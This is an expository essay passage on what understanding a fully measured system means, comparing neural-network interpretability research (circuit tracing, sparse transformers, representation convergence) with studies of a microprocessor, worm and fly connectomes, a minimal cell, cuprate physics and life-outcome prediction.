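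Four reruns can't give strong statistical evidence, however large the difference looks. If fine-tuning had no effect beyond run-to-run variation, the original model would in effect be a fifth run, and it could be the odd one out by chance up to one time in five. The team therefore relies mainly on the size of the effect and on the second model.

Rebuilding the list of links on a different type of graphics processor changed it about as much as changing the seed did, so the team had to compare lists built on the same type of processor.

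In the original Qwen, which had not undergone reinforcement learning, the top 1% of active features in the later layer already received 42.7% of the total weight of the links. Someone who examined only the copy trained with reinforcement learning could have mistaken this concentration for an effect of that training.

Chen and colleagues do not claim that fine-tuning changed the model's mechanism, and their experiment intervening on the links gave inconsistent results on that question. All the copies started from the same original model, and fine-tuning adjusted parameters equal to only 0.37% of the total. Networks trained from scratch would probably differ much more.

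### Comparing different designs

Punzo and colleagues found a circuit for living things in all four of their models, but the circuits differed greatly in size. The circuit in Qwen 3 used 1.74% of the model's connections to reach the required score, while those in the other models used 7 to 13%. Because the models are built from different components, researchers can't match their connections one by one to count how many the circuits share.

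One way around this is to compare how networks arrange their inputs instead of which parts they use. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Minyoung Huh and colleagues, 2024) took this approach and proposed that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they get larger and more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. The idea is that the same reality produces both pictures and sentences, so the best ways to predict them should have a lot in common.

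To test this, they took about a thousand pictures with captions, and gave the pictures to vision networks and the captions to language models. For each item $i$ they found the $k = 10$ items with the most similar activations in each network, and measured how many of these neighbours were the same:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathcal{N}_1(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_2(i)|}{k}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_1(i)$ and $\mathcal{N}_2(i)$ are the sets of neighbours in the two networks. Better language models agreed more with the vision networks, but the highest score was about 0.16. Perfect agreement would score 1, and chance gives about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement that leaves most of the differences unexplained.

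Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that common measures of similarity tend to rise as networks get wider or deeper, even when the networks are not converging. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The same items were still neighbours in different networks, so a weaker version of the hypothesis survives.

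Two networks could agree perfectly on the neighbours and still contain different circuits, just as two librarians could put the same books next to each other, one by subject and the other by catalogue number. The hypothesis is about what networks end up representing, whereas *Zoom In* also made a claim about the weights that compute those representations.

### Twenty million versions of a lobster's rhythm

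In a well-studied biological case, different parts produce the same behaviour. A small group of neurons in crabs and lobsters produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating three-part pattern that moves stomach muscles. In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder modelled this group as three cells joined by seven synapses. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations of five or six versions of each cell and five or six strengths for each synapse.

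About 4 million of these (20%) produced a rhythm of the right general kind, and 452,516 (2.2%) passed a stricter test that compared their timing with recordings from real lobsters. Within that smaller group, the same synapse could be weak in one version and strong in another while the rhythm stayed nearly the same, because other settings compensated. But the settings still mattered a lot, since almost 98% of the combinations failed the stricter test.

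Averaging the working versions isn't a safe way to find out what they have in common. Jorge Golowasch and colleagues (2002) collected settings that made a model neuron fire one spike per burst, then built a neuron from the averages, and it fired three spikes per burst. Averaging neural networks carries a similar risk. Two networks can do the same job with their neurons in a different order, and averaging their weights would usually give a network that does the job badly.

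### Explaining at a coarser level

When parts vary between systems, only some explanations of one system apply to another. Many versions of the lobster circuit share the order in which the cells fire and suppress each other, even though the exact strength of a given synapse differs between them. Similarly, "the fourth head in layer 3 attends to the previous token" may be true of only one language model, but many models have one head that records the previous token and a later head that uses it to continue repeated text. The unstable features in GPT-2 also covered a region that was more repeatable than their individual directions.

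An engineer can't use a coarser explanation to decide which neuron to remove, or to explain why two networks with the same score answer a particular question differently. A coarser explanation can also be so general that it would fit almost any network, and then agreement between networks means little. The right level of detail isn't always obvious in advance. Rai and colleagues' results suggest that even "how this network does this task" can be too coarse, because one network may handle different versions of a task with different mechanisms.

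Trott argues that researchers would need a theory of what makes two networks alike even if they automated the search for circuits and analysed every new network from scratch. They would need it at least to describe what the searches had found. The search would also have to give the same result each time it was run on the same network, and searches that use large dictionaries of features often do not.

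## What counts as understanding a system whose parts are known

Researchers who know all of a network's weights can still disagree about whether anyone understands the network, often because they mean different things by "understand". Some mean being able to predict what the network will do, and others mean having an explanation short enough to tell a colleague. People have had the same disagreement about chips, worms, crystals and societies.

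### Five tests

Someone might claim to understand a system because she can do any one of five things, and each suggests a way to measure how hard the system is to understand.

| Test | What the person can do | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Working by hand | Follow every step from input to output | Hours of work |
| Prediction | Say what the system will do in new cases | Size of the errors |
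| Intervention | Say what will happen if someone changes a part | Size of the errors, or number of interventions needed |
| Repair | Fix a broken system or build a working one | Hours of work, or number of changes |
| Short explanation | Explain the system in much less space than a full description takes | Description length |

Requiring someone to work through a network's computation by hand is a very strict test of understanding. A network with seven billion parameters does roughly 14 billion multiplications and additions for each token. A person who spent ten seconds on each operation would need more than 4,000 years to produce one token.

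For prediction, a common measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is what happened in case $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average outcome. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0. The cases have to be new ones, because anyone can "predict" results she has memorised.

A short explanation also has to be accurate. In *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, Gurushankar and Grover (2021) measure understanding by how far someone can compress a description of a system while keeping it faithful. They want the description to preserve both the system's output and how the system computes it.

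### Where the tests disagree

Short descriptions don't always help with prediction. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, compare him with an imaginary stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. Both results are shorter than the catalogue, but only Kepler's laws let an astronomer predict where Mars will be on a night that Brahe never recorded.

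Queloz and Beckmann argue that compression is a result of understanding, and they reject the popular view that the two are the same. They think that a person who understands a subject has a mental model of how its parts depend on each other, which lets her predict many of the facts instead of storing them separately. They also argue that people prefer a few simple principles partly for social reasons, since a person has to show others that she understands something and teach it to them. A system trained only to predict doesn't have to do either, so it can develop what they call "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for anyone to read.

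A method that predicts a system's behavior can also fail once someone intervenes in the system. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine, and it can also cause headaches. The Transmitter's *Trading places* points out that an algorithm could use such side effects to predict which patients are improving. But if a doctor treats the headaches with a painkiller, the prediction fails, because the painkiller does not change the Parkinson's symptoms.

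A perfect simulation would pass both of these tests, since its owner could change any part and watch what happens, but it might still give her no explanation shorter than the system. Gurushankar and Grover try to deal with this by combining the tests in their definition. Someone who claims to have reverse engineered a system has to write a short program that takes a desired behaviour and finds the fewest interventions that would produce it, where an intervention changes what one component computes at one moment. Because the program must be short, she can't store a copy of the whole system in it and try everything. Requiring the fewest interventions also stops her from replacing the system with a different one that behaves as desired.

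Gurushankar and Grover prove that, under certain assumptions, no program can solve every problem of this kind. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which says that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Particular systems may still be solvable, and Gurushankar and Grover solve several small examples themselves.

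### A radio with about a hundred parts

The repair test comes from a satirical essay by the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002), *Can a biologist fix a radio?* He had noticed that biologists seemed to understand some processes less as they published more about them. To find out why, he imagined his colleagues trying to repair a transistor radio. It had about a hundred components, roughly as many as the molecules in a reasonably complex cell signalling pathway.

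The biologists begin by buying a large supply of identical working radios. They sort the components by shape and colour, then remove them one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles and see which ones stop playing. One researcher discovers that the music stops without a certain wire, which turns out to connect a long metal object to everything else. The biologists name the object the Most Important Component. Then a student finds a graphite object that some radios need instead, and calls it the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone finds a switch that determines which of the two the radio uses. (They are presumably the aerials for different wavebands.)

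This work is enough to repair a radio with a visibly burnt part. It doesn't help if several adjustable components are out of tune, because neither their appearance nor their connections would show it. Lazebnik says that a trained repairman could fix the radio because engineers have a standard, quantitative language. A circuit diagram gives a capacitor's capacitance and leaves out its colour, and any engineer can recognise an amplifier in the diagram of an unfamiliar device. Lazebnik says his own radio stayed broken partly because he had lost its diagram.

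He thinks that past a certain number of components, only a genius can understand a system without formal tools. But he also describes complexity as a term "inversely related to the degree of understanding", since the same radio overwhelms a biologist and is easy for an engineer to understand. If "complex" just means "poorly understood", then people understand complex systems less well by definition, and we can't infer from this how adding parts affects understanding.

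### A microprocessor with 3,510 transistors

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out an experiment similar to the one Lazebnik had imagined, using the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had already dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the circuits through a microscope and worked out how 3,510 transistors were connected. The resulting simulation tracked the voltage on every wire, produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and could run old video games.

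Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They applied standard neuroscience methods and, unlike neuroscientists studying a brain, could check the results, because engineers know how this chip works at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes the numbers in a few small stores called registers, often using an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

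In one experiment they damaged the transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists do with lesions in brains. They forced each transistor to stay on and checked whether the chip still got as far as drawing the first frame of each game. Damaging 1,565 of the transistors had no effect, and damaging 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for exactly two games and 186 for only one. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

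The 186 transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and none is specific to a game such as Donkey Kong. A neuroscientist who interpreted this pattern as they would in a brain might still conclude that the transistors specialised in particular games. The results probably wouldn't carry over to other games.

Single lesions can also miss parts that back each other up. A researcher looking for such parts would have to damage transistors in combination, and 3,510 transistors form about 6.2 million pairs and 7.2 billion groups of three. Theorists have proved that for some circuits, the number of interventions needed grows exponentially with the number of parts.

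The other methods also found patterns that were real but easy to misread:

| Method | Finding | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | The five examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
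| Correlating 64 transistors | Very weak correlations between pairs, but strong coordination overall | Brain recordings look similar, although transistors interact in a very simple way |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms resembling brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality | Some real influences between regions | It also misses real influences |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its read-write signal | Finding these signals doesn't show how the chip processes information |

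Granger causality tests whether the past of one signal, $X$, helps to predict another, $Y$. A standard measure is

$$G_{X \to Y} = \ln \frac{\text{error variance using only } Y\text{'s past}}{\text{error variance using the pasts of } Y \text{ and } X}$$

which is zero if $X$'s past adds nothing. The test correctly found that the decoder affects the chip's status bits. In Pitfall, however, it found no influence of the accumulator (the register that holds results) on the other registers, although the accumulator does affect them.

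Jonas and Kording already had complete data on the chip, so more data wouldn't have helped. They suggest that researchers could have learned more by having the chip run code that repeated one operation, or by looking for adders that a theory had led them to expect. The wiring diagram was good enough to build a working simulation, so the team that made it had passed the rebuilding test. But none of the neuroscience methods produced an engineer's explanation of the chip from that diagram.

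### Whether the chip is a fair comparison

A chip may be an unusually bad subject for these methods. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, argues that engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer separate. Transistor designers don't need to think about games, and a game can run on different hardware, so an individual transistor has little to do with anything on the screen.

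Brains and neural networks don't have this separation. Development and learning change the behaviour of the whole by gradually adjusting the parts, so individual parts are more likely to track something in the outside world. Neuroscientists have found neurons that respond to pictures of Jennifer Aniston, and they can erase particular memories in animals. The essay argues that the same methods find much more in language models than in a chip, for the same reason, but that tracking and steering such variables falls well short of a full account of the mechanism in either brains or language models.

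Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, also prefers artificial networks to the chip for testing methods, because they resemble brains more closely and nobody knows in advance how they work. She sees this second difference as an advantage, since researchers who already know the answer may use that knowledge to reach it and then credit the method. Researchers can check a proposed explanation of a network by using it to predict the result of a new experiment.

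Feeling that an explanation makes sense isn't enough to show that it is right. Lindsay quotes the philosopher Carl Craver, who wrote that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". Her example is neuroscientists' common assumption that a neuron with a strong, clear response to something must be important for processing it. Experiments on artificial networks have found that such responses matter much less than this, and that networks with more of them can perform worse. So even if single parts are easier to interpret in a network than in a chip, the interpretable parts may not be the ones that the network's performance depends on.

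### A worm and a fly with known wiring

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete diagram of their connections in 1986. They could not tell from the diagram how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, which filled some of the gaps in the diagram, described such a diagram as probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but perhaps not sufficient.

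Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the wiring predicts the effects of an intervention. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while recording the others. For 23,433 pairs of neurons, they measured whether one neuron excited or inhibited the other, how strongly and how quickly. The results differed from predictions based on anatomy. They repeated the measurements in mutant worms and found that part of the difference came from chemical signals that travel outside the synapses and don't appear in the wiring diagram.

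Attempts to understand the worm and the chip fell short for somewhat different reasons. Jonas and Kording had every relevant fact about the chip but lacked a good way to analyse them, while the worm's diagram left out some of the interactions. Even when a system has few parts, researchers may not have found all the ways they affect each other.

Newer models add measurements of activity to the wiring. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes one such model of a core set of neurons involved in movement. Its builders stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time to produce a map like the one measured in real worms. Without stimulation, the model settled into a state that favoured moving forward.

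In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a simple model from the connections of more than 125,000 of them. In simplified form, the voltage $v_i$ of neuron $i$ follows

$$\tau \frac{dv_i}{dt} = v_{\text{rest}} - v_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j(t)$$

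Here $s_j(t)$ is the signal arriving from neuron $j$, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection, $v_{\text{rest}}$ is the resting voltage and $\tau$ sets how fast the voltage returns to rest. When $v_i$ reaches a threshold, neuron $i$ fires. When the team activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model accurately predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones the fly needs to extend its proboscis for feeding.

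The fly model has over 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet its wiring was enough for some good predictions, though the tests were very different. Randi and colleagues compared thousands of pairs across the worm's head, while the sugar result concerns one well-studied reflex. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review of wiring diagrams, also points out that the diagram doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits. A modeller has to infer that from the chemical the neuron probably releases, and estimate the connection's strength from the number of synapses. According to the review, such models are better suited to predicting the behaviour of populations of neurons than of single cells.

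### A cell that biologists built without understanding it

In 2016 Clyde Hutchison and colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute removed as many genes as they could from a bacterium with a synthetic genome. The result, JCVI-syn3.0, had 473 genes, fewer than any other known organism that can grow on its own in a laboratory. The team didn't know the biological function of 149 of them, nearly a third, although the cell died or grew poorly without most of these genes. By 2019 biologists working on a version with 493 genes had reduced the number of genes with unknown functions to about 90.

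The physicist Richard Feynman wrote on his blackboard, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." The minimal cell shows that people can also create something without understanding it. Its makers couldn't explain it, but they knew which genes it needed from removing genes and seeing which cells died.

JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with a minimal synthetic genome, often divided into cells of odd shapes and sizes. In 2021 James Pelletier and colleagues found that putting back seven genes restored normal division. Two were known division genes, one coded for an enzyme with an unknown target, and four coded for membrane proteins of unknown function. Biologists can therefore repair a cell without knowing what most of the replacement parts do, much as Lazebnik's biologists could replace a burnt radio component without knowing its function.

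### Silicon and the copper oxides

Physicists understand some materials very well by nearly all of these tests. Pure silicon has about $5 \times 10^{22}$ atoms per cubic centimetre but only about $10^{10}$ free electrons at room temperature, so it conducts badly. According to semiconductor theory, each phosphorus atom added to the crystal supplies roughly one more free electron. Replacing one silicon atom in five million with phosphorus therefore adds about $10^{16}$ free electrons per cubic centimetre, a million times the original number. Engineers can work this out on paper, and the chip industry relies on such calculations.

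The theory has also predicted behaviour that nobody had seen. In the 1980s Marvin Cohen and colleagues calculated that silicon would become a superconductor in a crystal form that exists only under high pressure, and experiments confirmed it. Density functional theory calculates the energies of crystals consistently, but its usual approximations give only about half the measured energy gap that electrons in silicon must cross to carry a current. Physicists need more laborious methods to get the gap right.

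The cuprates are crystals containing layers of copper and oxygen, and some of them superconduct at temperatures above 100 kelvin. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered the first superconducting cuprate in 1986. Physicists know which atoms cuprates contain and how they are arranged, and can turn their superconductivity on or off by changing the composition. Electrons in a superconductor move in pairs, and in conventional superconductors the vibrations of the crystal hold the pairs together. Many physicists think magnetic interactions hold the pairs together in cuprates, but after 40 years they still don't agree on an explanation.

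Many theorists study a drastically simplified version of a cuprate called the Hubbard model. It describes electrons that hop between neighbouring sites on a grid and repel each other when two share a site:

$$H = -t \sum_{\langle i,j \rangle,\,\sigma} c^{\dagger}_{i\sigma} c_{j\sigma} + U \sum_i n_{i\uparrow} n_{i\downarrow}$$

The first sum describes electrons hopping between sites, with strength $t$, and the second adds an energy $U$ for each site with two electrons. The model fits on one line, but its consequences are extremely hard to work out. A site can be empty, hold an electron of either spin, or hold one of each, so a grid of 100 sites has $4^{100}$ arrangements, or about $10^{60}$. In 2020 Mingpu Qin and colleagues concluded from large calculations that the simplest version doesn't superconduct in the conditions most relevant to cuprates. In 2024 several of the same physicists found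 that the model does superconduct if electrons can also hop diagonally.

A short description of a system isn't enough to understand it if nobody can work out the description's consequences. The short program that generates AlphaGo Zero's weights is one such description.

Physicists understand silicon much better than cuprates, and the number of atoms can't explain why, since pieces of the same size contain similar numbers. The main difference is how the electrons interact. In silicon, a theorist can treat each electron as if it moved independently through the average effect of all the others. This approximation fails in cuprates because the electrons repel each other too strongly.

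### Predicting how children's lives turn out

Social scientists rarely have anything like the Hubbard model, but they often have a lot of data. The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well they could use it to predict what would happen to particular people. Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who published the results in 2020, used a study that had followed thousands of children born in large American cities around the year 2000. They gave researchers 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine. The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15:

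- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- the family's level of material hardship
- whether the family had suffered an eviction
- whether the child's main carer had lost a job
- whether the carer had taken part in job training

The organisers released the outcomes for half the families and held back the rest for scoring. They received valid predictions from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. The best $R^2$ on the held-back families was about 0.2 for hardship and for grades, and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. An $R^2$ of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than if the team had predicted the average for every family ($\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$). With an $R^2$ of 0.05, it was less than 3% smaller.

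The organisers had also prepared simple models with four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born, and the fourth was usually an earlier measurement of the outcome. The best submissions did only slightly better than these models. The teams tended to make large errors on the same families whatever method they used, so a better algorithm alone would probably not have solved the problem.

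Sociologists may still know something about families despite the poor scores. A researcher might know from a randomised trial that free tutoring raises grades slightly on average, and so be able to predict the average effect of an intervention without being able to say which children will do well. Weaver's insurance company is in the same position with its customers. But someone who claims to understand how particular lives turn out would have done badly on this test.

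The low scores have several possible causes. The data had about three times as many variables as families, which makes it hard to learn a complicated pattern reliably. The surveys also missed many events, and six years passed between the last background data and the outcomes. In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues reported on interviews with 40 of the families and concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable, even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

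### What complete measurement would leave out

Missing data may partly explain poor predictions, but complete data might not be enough for understanding. In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) imagine that neuroscientists can measure every connection in a circuit, all its activity and how it learns. They could then build a simulation detailed down to the molecules in each neuron. But if running it were the only way to predict behaviour, Gao and Ganguli would be reluctant to say that anyone understood the brain.

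They prefer a standard that they attribute to Feynman, which is that people understand a theory in physics when they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. Their example is the flow of fluids. Engineers can't solve the equations exactly for most flows, but they know that much depends on a single number,

$$Re = \frac{\rho v L}{\mu}$$

where $\rho$ is the fluid's density, $v$ its speed, $L$ the size of the object in its way and $\mu$ the fluid's viscosity. Below the speeds at which the fluid compresses noticeably, steady flows around objects of the same shape have the same pattern if this number is the same. An engineer can therefore learn about a large pipe from a small one.

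Artificial networks already come close to this thought experiment, yet in 2015 Gao and Ganguli judged that researchers still lacked a meaningful understanding of them. They did list a few general results that researchers had reached without simulating a network in detail, such as results on how depth affects the functions a network can compute.

Gao and Ganguli also found that neuroscientists may not need to measure every part. At the rate recording methods were improving, recording from all the neurons in a typical mammalian circuit would not be possible for over a century. But in many experiments, a few combined patterns account for most of the activity of hundreds of neurons. According to their theory, the number of neurons a researcher has to record grows with the logarithm of the task's complexity, which is roughly the number of distinct activity patterns the task could produce. If the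 complexity rises from 100 to 10,000, she needs to record only about twice as many neurons, however many the circuit contains. Recordings from monkeys reaching in eight directions fitted the prediction. The theory assumes that the patterns are spread fairly randomly over the neurons. The researcher also recovers the overall course of the activity during that task, which may leave open how the circuit produces it.

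Some researchers would ideally like to understand every circuit that could do a given job. One study counted the possible gene networks that could run the yeast cell cycle. Of the astronomical number it found, only 3% were more robust than yeast's own, which suggests that evolution favoured robustness.

### Whether evolved systems are readable

*Book Review: Design Principles of Biological Circuits* opens with an electronic circuit that a biologist had evolved by random changes and selection. An electrical engineer he showed it to refused to analyse it "because it was not designed to be understandable by humans". The reviewer once thought that nobody should expect simple explanations of organisms or neural networks either, since no one designed them, but the book, by the biologist Uri Alon, helped change his mind.

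One of Alon's examples is the network of genes that control each other in the bacterium *E. coli*. His map has 424 genes or groups of genes and 519 connections. If each connection led to a random target, it would have a 1 in 424 chance of leading back to its starting point, so about $519/424 \approx 1.2$ genes would control themselves. In the real network, 40 do. The real network also has 42 feed-forward loops, in which one gene controls a second and both control a third, compared with about 1.7 in a random network. These loops have recognisable uses, such as filtering a signal.

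The reviewer's explanation is that a cell has to work despite constant random variation, and few designs can do that. For example, the number of receptors on a cell's surface varies by chance, which could distort the signal they pass inside. Some cells avoid this with receptors that both activate and deactivate the signalling molecule. If there are $R$ receptors and $A$ of the $T$ molecules are active, the two rates balance when

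$$k_1 R\,(T - A) = k_2 R A, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = \frac{k_1}{k_1 + k_2}\,T$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants. $R$ cancels out, so having 20% more receptors doesn't change the final signal. A biologist who didn't know this might think it wasteful for a receptor to undo its own work.

These examples give short explanations of pieces of a cell, but they don't allow anyone to predict the behaviour of a whole bacterium. A book about design principles will also naturally concentrate on the pieces that have them. Such explanations can leave out a lot, as the genes of unknown function in the minimal cell show.

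Whittington and Dorrell (2026) similarly argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that a few biological constraints on brains, combined with the demands of a task, often lead to neurons that each represent one meaningful thing. Two of these constraints are that a neuron can't fire at a negative rate and that firing uses energy.

Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent quantities, $x$ and $y$, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If each neuron represents one quantity, the average energy, measured as the sum of the squared firing rates, is

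$$E[x^2 + y^2] = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The neurons could instead carry the mixtures $(x+y)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt{2}$. These hold the same information and would use the same energy, but the second is sometimes negative. Adding $1/\sqrt{2}$ to it keeps it from going negative but raises the average energy by 75%, to $7/6$. An energy-saving brain should therefore keep the two quantities in separate neurons, where an experimenter can find them more easily.

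Whittington and Dorrell suggest that this makes the brain a more interpretable network than people often think. They admit the idea is far from proven. Most of their examples come from the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, and in areas such as vision, researchers often don't know which algorithm the brain uses, or even what task it is solving.

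## How well large networks are understood, and what size does to it

Researchers can measure far more of a trained network than of any brain. In his 2021 essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Chris Olah, who led the *Zoom In* study of an image classifier, listed six advantages that made his job much easier than a neuroscientist's. They still hold for some of today's language models, but several are weaker than they were for image networks, and nearly all require access to the weights.

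### Olah's advantages on today's models

| Advantage in 2021 | Language model with public weights | Language model behind a company's interface |
|---|---|---|
| Record every neuron for any input | Yes | No |
| Know every weight | Yes, but a single weight rarely means much | No |
| Many neurons share the same weights | Partly | Partly, but outsiders can't see them |
| Design an input that excites a chosen neuron | Harder than with images | No |
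| Delete or change any part | Yes | No |
| Study the same network as everyone else | Yes | Only while the company keeps it available and unchanged |

Recordings are still exact, and a researcher who forgot to record something can go back to the same, unchanged neurons. The volume of data is a nuisance, since a network with 300,000 neurons produces about 600 gigabytes of activations for every million tokens it processes.

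Choosing the inputs is a bigger problem. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott describe researchers who looked for the sentences that activated one neuron most strongly in the language model BERT. The sentences had a clear theme, but when the researchers used a different collection of text, the same neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence. Nobody can check a neuron against all of the model's training text, either. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, calculates that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to get through the training text of GPT-3, which is small by current standards.

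Olah wrote that a patient researcher can read algorithms directly off a network's weights. This is true of some circuits in image networks, but superposition makes it much harder to say what any one weight does in an ordinary language model.

Image networks have unusually few distinct neurons to study because they share weights. They apply the same detector at every position in the picture, which can cut the number of distinct neurons in their early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. Olah counts about 1,000 neurons in the early vision of InceptionV1, few enough for a small team to look at every one, compared with about 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain. A language model also reuses its weights at every position in the text, but each neuron within a layer has its own weights, which leaves far too many neurons to examine by hand.

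Researchers can also create an image that excites a chosen neuron by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels to make the neuron respond more. A complete dog's head in the resulting image suggests that the neuron detects whole heads, while a lone ear suggests that it detects ears. This is harder with text because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted in small steps. Hendrycks and Hiscott object that even for images, results that haven't been hand-picked are often too strange to match with any human concept.

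Researchers can change a network's parts at least as effectively as they could in 2021. Olah's examples include deleting neurons so that an image generator stopped drawing trees, and making a game-playing program unable to see one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes a version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge even in unrelated conversations after researchers strengthened its feature for the bridge.

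### Who can look inside

People who study the same artificial network can examine the same neurons and build on each other's findings, whereas neuroscientists can't share a neuron with each other. Olah and his colleagues all knew neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 as a car detector. When a researcher elsewhere posted a picture made with the network's neurons, Olah could recognise by eye which neurons the researcher had used.

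The leading commercial language models can't become a shared specimen like this while their weights are secret. Anthropic (2025) released software that lets anyone trace some of the steps inside popular models with public weights, but it did not release the weights of Claude. When a finding about the inside of Claude is published, other researchers can test whether something similar happens in a different model, but they can't rerun the original experiment.

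### What current methods explain

Anthropic's tracing method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led a model from one prompt to its next word. Researchers train a more readable component, a transcoder, to approximate what the model's layers of neurons do. They replace those layers with the transcoder and trace how its features affect one another and the output. Amodei gives the example of a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with one for "capital" to produce "Austin".

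The researchers who developed these graphs got satisfying insight from them for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This falls short of explaining a quarter of the model's behaviour, because the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as insight, and even a satisfying graph can leave out part of the computation. A graph may also describe the replacement model more accurately than the original.

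Feature counts give another rough measure of progress. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, researchers have found at most about 3%. This percentage is uncertain because two dictionaries trained on the same network often contain different features.

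In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to train networks that would be easier to understand from the start. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand, so each neuron had only a few connections. The models learned to predict Python code.

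The team then wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways to continue a program. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that still did it well, with everything outside the circuit frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones in ordinary models with a similar loss.

One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this has only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark, then copies its type to the end of the text.

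Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 for one bracket in 10 tokens. This suggested that the model would confuse a long nested list with a flat one. Gao and colleagues tried this, and the model did fail on longer lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability that they hadn't designed to be readable.

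Predicting a failure that nobody had seen is good evidence of understanding, but so far that evidence covers very little. The team chose three circuits because they looked simple and worked them out by hand, which took a researcher about a day each. They say sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the leading models. Their attempt to use a sparse model as a readable stand-in for an ordinary one is still preliminary.

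*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models passed two complementary interpretability checks, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. Any figure for the share of a sparse network that researchers can explain needs care, because a zero weight is trivial to explain. If 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, someone who understands none of the others can still claim to explain 99.9% of the network.

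### Whether larger networks are less readable

Studies from 2023 gave mixed results on how size affects interpretability. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and then predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The method did worse on larger models, possibly because neurons in later layers are harder to describe.

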